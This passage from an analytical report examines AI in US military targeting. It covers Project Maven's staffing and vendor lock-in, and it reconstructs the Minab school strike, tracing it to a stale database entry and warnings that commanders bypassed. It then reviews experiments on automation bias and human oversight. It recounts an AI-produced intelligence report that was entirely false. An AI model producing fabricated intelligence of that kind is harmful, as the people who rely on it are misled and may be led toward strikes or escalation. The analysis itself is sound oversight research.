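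Much of the saving may have come from combining data rather than from AI predictions. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that held for all 2,000 people, and software did all the gathering, about 60 people could do the same analysis without any AI image recognition. This is only a rough bound, but it fits Stanley's testimony that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow".

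The 20 also had help from at least 21 companies, which developed and tested the system in 90-day rounds. Some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers. When the weather changed and the algorithms got worse, soldiers noticed and asked the developers to improve them. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. That is a good way to handle distribution shift, but it's hard to see how 100,000 users could each have an engineer nearby.

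Army leaders hope that such a system will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If 20 people did this, each would have 72 seconds per decision. At 20 minutes per decision, the Army would need about 333 people. Maven reduces the staff needed to collect data and pass targets along, but the number needed to check targets depends on how carefully a force wants to check them.

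### Logistics has lagged behind targeting

Goldfarb and Lindsay's four-way table puts logistics and administration in the cell where automation should be easiest, and the evidence on administration fits. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had over 1.2 million users by May 2026, according to Stanley, far more than Maven. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley estimates that 90% of the language in defence contracts is standard, which makes routine updates an obvious job for AI. But the user count shows little about quality. Just over 30,000 people had received training through the portal, about one for every 40 users.

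Logistics fits less well. The Defense Logistics Agency lists over 200 uses for AI and has 55 models at various stages of deployment, according to RUSI. But in September Stanley rated the department's tactical work above its logistics, the reverse of the order in the table. Harper reports that he said of tactical uses, "We're really good at that," but said the department was "not good at" understanding its whole data architecture and integrating its supply chains and logistics. The Iran war had shown that planners needed a 90-day picture of the munitions stock.

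Supply data is plentiful, but much of it probably sits in separate systems, and some belongs to companies that have not yet delivered the parts. Targeting data was also scattered until the Pentagon spent nine years and a great deal of money combining it. An organisation's ability to combine its data seems to matter as much as how much it has, but the table doesn't account for this. Scattered data could be counted as sparse, but the table predicts nothing if people decide which cell a task belongs in after seeing how adoption went.

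The table holds up better on targeting than Stanley's remark suggests. It implied that armed forces would risk striking the wrong things if they automated the work, not that they would be unable to automate it, and being "good at" tactical uses could just mean being fast. In command, language models now draft courses of action and people still choose between them. This matches the table's prediction but is only weak support for it, because armed forces might leave that choice to people however good the software was, so that somebody could be held to account.

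Faster targeting also made munitions scarce. Hitting 13,000 targets in 38 days means about 340 a day, and Stanley wondered whether the supply chains could support that for months or years. In the economists' account, data and judgement become more valuable when prediction gets easier. In Iran, easier prediction also seems to have raised the value of munitions and of knowing how many were left.

### Closed networks and few suppliers

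A company can often start using a new commercial model on the day of its release. The Pentagon has cut the time it takes to choose a vendor from months to days, but according to Defense One, the whole process, from announcing a need to getting permission to run the software on its networks, can still take 18 months. Training a model on secret data also requires secure computers, and Mazol said the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres for this. Computing centres can also become targets, and Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

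Some of this delay is worthwhile, since a hacked targeting system would be a disaster. But permission to operate depends mainly on security, and checks on whether the software works seem weaker. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide testing of major weapons systems and work on the risk of civilian harm. They also question whether it gets enough data from suppliers to monitor their proprietary software. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS argue that the Pentagon has no systematic framework for benchmarking AI. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not set and tracked concrete goals for its wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Maven is now central to that effort.

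Slow approval makes it harder to replace a supplier. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, Claude was the language model inside Maven. CSIS quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying, "We were single-threaded on one vendor," and he could not easily bring in other vendors. RUSI adds that removing a model from classified systems means disentangling equipment, people and knowledge.

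The Pentagon has since found other model suppliers, but its dependence on Palantir may be harder to reduce. Within a year of the first contract in May 2024, the spending ceiling rose from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Maven has replaced six to ten older systems, which is efficient but leaves less to fall back on. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the main command platform would lock the department in "for a decade". Businesses get locked in too, but a bank that relies on one cloud provider can usually plan a switch and is unlikely to have to make it during a war.

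### Mistakes that nobody can count

Small teams and quick fielding are only an advantage if forces strike the right targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after it arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), but the finding doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified in other theatres, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of policy. The finding does count against claims that AI had already made strikes safer.

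Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistakes were the inference about who was in it and the decision to fire.

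Even the armed forces may not know how often such things happen. According to Airwars, the US military accepted that an air strike in Iraq in February 2024 had unintentionally killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. An official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. A spokesperson later said that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare their error rate with that of other strikes.

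People can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks that allowed AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then. The researchers caught the error because they had randomly chosen which tasks allowed AI. The Pentagon has published no such comparison for the strikes on Iran.

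Maven's use would probably have grown in 2026 even if many of its targets had been wrong, because a war had started, the older systems were being phased out, and the deputy secretary had ordered the services to adopt Maven. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. That doesn't prove that Maven's targets were wrong, because the software could have identified the right missile sites even if bombing them couldn't win the war.

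Adoption has been harder in armed forces than in most businesses only in the sense that errors do far more harm. American forces have fielded AI at a commercial pace where leaders pushed for it, and their targeting cells seem to need fewer people. But a company that sends 1% of 13,000 parcels to the wrong address can refund 130 customers. If 1% of 13,000 targets are wrong, forces have attacked 130 places they should have left alone, and most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation that made the mistake. Those people can't take their custom elsewhere, so a headquarters can go on using a bad targeting system for much longer than a company could keep selling a bad product.

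## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the Iran war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reporters have since traced how the school ended up on an American target list. One wrong database entry seems to have passed almost every check in the targeting procedure. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has kept its own inquiry secret.

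### The strike and the dead

US officials said air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the attack on the school came an hour later, according to Amnesty International. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

Sources disagree about how many missiles hit the school. Just Security reports three in rapid succession. It says that after the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second hit that room. The Iranian Red Crescent described two bombings 40 minutes apart, according to Anadolu's *CNN*, a Turkish summary of CNN's coverage. The New York Times (2026), working from satellite images and videos, describes one precision strike. A gap of 40 minutes would have given planners time to look at the site again.

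The death toll is also uncertain. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, most of them children. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, a count Cohen quotes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Just Security reports that at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents died, while The Decoder, following the Los Angeles Times, gives an estimate of 120 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* matched some names on lists of the dead to body bags and caskets. Amnesty could not speak to witnesses or families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

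The strongest evidence that US forces were responsible is the military's own preliminary finding, which The New York Times reported on 11 March. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, and officials had little reason to invent a conclusion that contradicted him. The United States is also the only country in the war known to use Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a video shows one hitting the naval base beside the school that day. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that missile fragments photographed in front of the ruined school looked like parts of a Tomahawk, although CNN could not confirm that they came from the strike.

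### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the base, which the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards still used. A fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the school from the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that the watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

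The Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated its entry after the building changed, so the entry still labelled the school as a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on a US target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The missile therefore probably hit its intended target, and a more accurate weapon would not have spared the school.

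At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation retold by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, so a finding in an unconnected tool reaches it only if somebody enters it.

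The imagery used for the target was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites, so it would have dated from about 2019. But ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) reports that commercial images from 2018 already showed the bright walls and a football pitch. Old imagery may therefore be only part of the explanation. The pictures on file may have shown a school that nobody recognised, or nobody may have looked at them again before the strike.

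In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Both MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS, indicated that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Common Dreams reports that senior officials also received messages about the problem. Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

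According to an account relayed by Xinhua's 袁, Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets during that rush, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, some of them ten years old. This order makes sense for protecting American troops, but in the terms of the strike calculation, staff ranked entries by V, the value of hitting the target, and gave too little weight to the chance that an entry was wrong or to L, the harm if it was. A fixed naval base in a town would have ranked much higher on a list ordered by expected harm to civilians.

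Central Command officers then created the coordinates from the old entry. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. In March, investigators had not yet established why this did not happen. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article by Albergotti (2026), reports that reviewers would normally also have looked over the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did.

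It is also unclear whether Central Command asked for the optional vetting of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Lawyers also take part in targeting, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated classification would not have revealed the mistake.

Reviews that all start from the same entry provide much less protection than independent reviews. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a wrongly listed school in one in 10 cases. If they check independently, all three will miss it in only one in 1,000 cases. If the second and third only confirm that the paperwork matches the entry, the chance of missing it stays at one in 10.

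This kind of failure predates Maven. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental targeting of civilians, but Hegseth "dramatically scaled back" the office before the war, according to Michigan Public (2026). Human Rights Watch notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years, partly by using teams that advise on the civilian surroundings of a target. Lawfare argues that the investigation should consider whether dismantling these safeguards helped make the attack possible.

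The staff cuts probably removed one chance to catch the error but did not cause it. A reviewer assigned to check what stands next to a naval base has a good chance of finding a school there. But none of these accounts identifies a reviewer who would have examined the Minab target and had lost their post. The target's entry had also been wrong since at least 2016, so the error had survived years in which the Pentagon was adding civilian protections.

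The shortage of people who check targets goes back further. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He still saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

### The dispute over AI's part

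Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how the military was using it in Iran. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said that the base had probably been on a list that people had built over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

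Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it. Even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it holds only if someone sets the software to do so. A model given only the old entry would have had no more evidence of a school than the officers did.

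A different account appeared in September. According to American media reports relayed by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV on ifeng, Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI was one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

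The two accounts are compatible. People created the entry and failed to correct it, and nothing in the reporting suggests that software chose the building. But staff who believe that software checks for old entries have less reason to check for themselves.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much such a belief matters. Suppose again that about 18% of ten-year-old entries are wrong, and that staff think Maven flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones. They would conclude that an entry without a flag has only about a 2% chance of being wrong. If Maven doesn't check for age at all, the chance is still 18%. The lack of a flag may have reassured staff, whereas in the usual form of automation bias people trust an output.

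The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, because staff had little apparent reason to wait for Maven to flag old entries if the databases already carried warnings. Perhaps senior commanders saw the warnings and more junior staff relied on Maven. A general notice that Iranian targets need updating also doesn't identify the worst entries among thousands, and staff may have hoped that Maven would. It is unclear whether the warnings were visible in Maven.

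Just Security also raises the possibility that a tool such as Maven gave the old label a "false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible because an old entry can look as current as the fresh radar and drone data on the same map. Software may also have contributed by letting staff process over 1,000 targets in a day, which increased the number of old entries that could turn into strikes before anyone had checked them. Former officials made a similar point to O'Connor about the whole war, saying that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

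Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. She is right to blame the Pentagon rather than the software, since people decided how far to rely on the software and how much checking to require. But to prevent another such strike, a force still needs to know whether its software led staff to check less.

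Any role AI played in the Minab strike may be hard to establish, since the US military could not tell whether AI had played a part in the earlier strikes covered by Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the records for Minab are no better, investigators will have to rely on what staff remember about the software and how much they trusted it.

### An inquiry that stayed secret

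The military normally studies a strike in three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did, were finished within a week and pointed to US responsibility, according to Cohen's sources. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this review by early July. The sources called that unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

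Officials disagree about the reason. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that they had been obliterated. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. Both explanations could be true, but the first source said the two reviews could have run at the same time.

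Central Command received the general's findings in April and kept them. The official explained that the failures went back years and needed further examination. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see the staff interviews, even though other commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from them.

At the start of July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, according to South China Morning Post's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US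 forces had led to the strike, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility by 20 September, according to ifeng, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the inquiry since.

### Did US forces take all feasible precautions?

Just Security argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires at least reasonably current data. The base was a fixed site that US forces could observe, and the school was visible in unclassified satellite images. On this view, failing to verify the building's status was a separate violation of the law from attacking a civilian object. Human Rights Watch agrees that US forces "clearly" did not take all feasible precautions, and says the strike can't be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

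The best defence is that officers acted in good faith on the information they had. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The New York Times notes that information sometimes goes unverified in a fast-moving situation such as the first days of a war. But this was a deliberate target that could have been checked years earlier, and the United States and Israel decided when to start the campaign, so they created much of the time pressure themselves.

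CNN's later report further weakens the defence. Just Security published its analysis in March, before CNN's sources described the warnings. An old label may be enough to support a reasonable belief if nobody has questioned it, but it is much weaker support if the database also indicates that it needs updating. Even under the loosely worded American presumption of protected status, a label with such a warning should count for little.

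A breach of the duty to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. Just Security argues that under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and that even gross negligence would not be enough. Human Rights Watch and Lawfare treat recklessness as something that may be enough. Amnesty International (2026) likewise says the strike could amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack, which would have to be investigated as a war crime.

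The reported warnings support a case for recklessness more than one for intent. They gave commanders reason to think some targets might no longer be military, but as far as is known, they did not identify this target as a school. Ignoring that risk could be reckless even if no one intended to attack children.

Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because negligence is enough. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person had a duty to check the entry, knew or should have known about that duty, and failed to carry it out. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel. Many officers also shared responsibility for verification, so each could say they expected somebody else to do it.

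The number and timing of the missiles could lead to a separate finding. If planners programmed all of them in advance and nobody reassessed the site after the first impact, this would raise further doubts about whether the attackers met their duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

### Where a different design could have stopped the strike

Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Others had reviewed the building without correcting the entry, so a linked note might also have gone unread. The link would not have helped with sites where no analyst had noticed a change. More warnings would probably have helped little, since commanders reportedly bypassed the existing ones.

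The most promising time to intervene was when Central Command officers turned the entry into coordinates. The software could have blocked them from generating coordinates from an overdue entry until a named person had compared it with a recent image. This check would not have required anyone to find the 2019 note. The building was not going to move, and the sports field, the coloured walls and the people in the yard were all visible.

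Such checks would also have been feasible. At 20 minutes each, checking 1,000 fixed targets takes about 333 hours, or one eight-hour day for 42 people. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens to hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. The full list had more than 1,000 targets and proper validation takes longer than 20 minutes, but 20 minutes is enough for a first look at whether a site still appears military.

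This check would probably have stopped the strike, but commanders who were willing to ignore warnings might also have waived the rule, or a tired reviewer might have approved the entry after a glance. Satellite images and several news organisations support the history of the building and its outdated label, but the account of bypassed warnings comes from three anonymous sources, and the account of overreliance on Maven comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. If the inquiry shows that somebody examined a recent image and mistook the school for a barracks, requiring another look at the same image might not have been enough. A comparison with public maps or business listings would have had a better chance of revealing the school.

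## How well people catch errors in machine recommendations

A second look at the Minab target would have helped only if the reviewer had noticed the school. Most plans for using AI safely in targeting rely on people to notice such errors, but there is little evidence of how often they do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

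### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as by approving a strike on a clinic that the software labels a barracks. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike may have made an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been better.

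Accepting a machine's error and overruling a correct machine can both be fatal. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also overruled a computer, correctly judging that an early-warning system's report of an American missile launch was a false alarm. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people imagine someone like Petrov when they call for a "human in the loop". But the Vincennes crew were also in the loop, and willingness to overrule a machine helps only when people can tell that it is wrong.

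### When people rely on machines too much

People are worse at catching errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that a reviewer who has checked 200 recommendations without finding a mistake has learned that checking usually finds nothing.

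More accurate software is still better overall. Suppose one system gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and alert reviewers catch 80 of them, which leaves 20 errors. A better system that gets only 10 wrong leaves at most 10 errors, even if its reviewers have stopped checking. But if conditions change, such as when the better system is used in a new landscape, it could start getting hundreds wrong after its reviewers have lost the habit of checking.

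Time pressure and heavy workloads probably make overreliance worse, although the evidence is mostly argument. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's report, holds that automation bias is strongest where speed matters most, and that operators can't be relied on to spot outputs that are confident but wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a similar case about speed and the duty to take precautions. Just Security adds that fast operations also risk confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

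That second danger can be tested. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a year-long study that uses virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. The researchers announced it in June 2026 and have no results yet. Even a clear result would apply only by analogy to analysts who no longer read satellite images unaided.

The effect of expertise is less straightforward. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reported a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The relation between people's background in AI and their overreliance on it resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. If that is right, a short introduction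 to AI could make an officer trust it too much, while deeper knowledge would correct the mistake. However, few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's marks. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These people came from nine countries, so they do not represent the American public.

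Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could then revise their answer. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and the adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

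| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

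Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted estimates were 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

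Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference. That is possible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups. The public got 52% right in practice, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to advice. The cadets were much better at the task and had more reason to stick with their answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill. In the same model, people's background in AI did not detectably affect how often they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets. The groups also took the survey three years apart, while AI tools were spreading quickly.

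The cadets' response to the adviser's description is harder to interpret. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which the researchers count as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory, trusting a well-tested system more is sensible. In the experiment, however, chance determined whether the adviser was right, regardless of how it was described. The description alone made the cadets more likely to change their answers, but it had almost no effect on the public. A reassuring description can also be wrong, as it would have been for the Air Force program that greatly overestimated its own success rate.

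### How common was algorithm aversion?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, which are probably far too high. They conclude that people in the experiment were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

The paper says this analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but it also appears to include rounds in which the two agreed from the start. Cadets completed 2,360 rounds, 44% of them with AI advice and half of them easy, which makes about 519 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516. The researchers count people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

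This problem does not undermine the comparison of automation bias, because switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice is a mistake either way. But the experiment is a poor measure of how often people reject good advice. Even when people do reject it, they may be confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of machines, as the researchers acknowledge.

### From aircraft silhouettes to a targeting cell

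The West Point result is encouraging, but reviewing real targets differs from the experiment in ways that mostly make errors harder to catch. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Users would soon stop trusting a real system that failed so often, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people are least alert when errors are rare. A study in which 1 recommendation in 50 was wrong would be a better test, though it would need many more rounds.

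Participants in the easy rounds could also see everything they needed to check the advice, whereas a reviewer deciding whether a former barracks is now a clinic may have only the old database entry on which the recommendation is based. Because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, the experiment did not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something the software failed to flag.

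The cadets were not yet officers, and they were working alone for course credit. Experienced targeteers might do better because they know what a school looks like from above, or worse because they have so often seen the software get it right. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. They also point out that orders can cause overreliance even when the operator is not biased. If a headquarters tells staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, an obedient reviewer will pass on its errors.

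### The time it takes to check a thousand targets

If a headquarters received 1,000 proposed targets a day, roughly the number US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, reviewing each for 30 minutes would take 500 reviewer-hours, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. A large armed force could staff that. Ten reviewers on the same shifts would have about seven minutes per target.

The average does not show the delays that occur when many targets arrive at once. Forty-two people can review 84 targets an hour. If software produces 250 in one hour, the last will wait about three hours even if nothing else arrives. A strike on a fixed building can wait that long, but a strike on a moving launcher may not be able to, so commanders will be tempted to shorten every review to clear the queue. A second reviewer for each target would double the staff to about 84 people.

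How much time reviewers get is often disputed. Kahn and colleagues consider early reports that reviewers approved Lavender's recommendations within seconds "likely incorrect", and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

### Errors in data that the reviewer shares

Even reviewers with plenty of time can't catch an error if all their information contains it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and that reviewers can't catch 30 of these because they rely on the same faulty data, such as an outdated database entry. If they catch 80% of the other 20, they remove 16 wrong targets and leave 34. If all 50 errors were catchable, the same 80% rate would remove 40 and leave 10.

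These figures are also illustrative, but they show why improving the reviewers has limited value. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they can detect catch only 32% of all errors. Perfect reviewers would still miss 30 wrong targets. If ordinary reviewers had an independent source for half of those 30, they would catch 28 of the 50 errors and miss 22.

The uncatchable errors also make the software look more accurate to reviewers than it is. They find 16 mistakes in 1,000 targets, so the system appears to be right more than 98% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. At 24 targets a shift, a reviewer would find a mistake about once every two or three shifts. The headquarters would spend about 31 hours on review for each mistake found, and an officer looking for savings might conclude that the reviews were too long. Shared data can therefore encourage automation bias as well as hide errors.

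*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident during the Iran war. In the spring, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had used AI to produce, was "entirely false". US forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. One source believed that the incident "almost started a war".

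Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but it is not publicly known how the analyst used AI, or whether other evidence available at the time should have raised doubt. Human checking failed at first, but somebody caught the error just in time. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while having "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". An officer who later receives only the finished report can see even less of where the data came from.

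### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI in the military. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists none from the Pentagon or Palantir, whose representatives might have disagreed or supplied figures.

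The warning is still logically sound. In the example above, a person approves every target and 34 wrong ones get through, yet an official could truthfully say that no strike went ahead without human approval. To have real control, the person would also need enough time and independent information to spot a bad target, and the power to stop the attack. It remains uncertain how often reviewers in actual operations lack these things, and neither the West Point experiment nor the illustrative sums measure this.

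Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security", but draws a different conclusion because she thinks human intervention can also make things worse. For example, when a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, its pilot keeps both hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots, who remain responsible for the aircraft, to try to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely.

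The Navy launch example is a good counterexample to the claim that more human control is always safer, but it is a weaker guide to targeting. Engineers understand the physics of a launch, crews repeat it constantly, and everyone knows within seconds whether it worked. A headquarters may never learn whether the building it struck was military. Without that feedback, it can't establish that its software deserves the trust a Navy pilot places in the flight computer.

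### Do people with AI make fewer mistakes than people alone?

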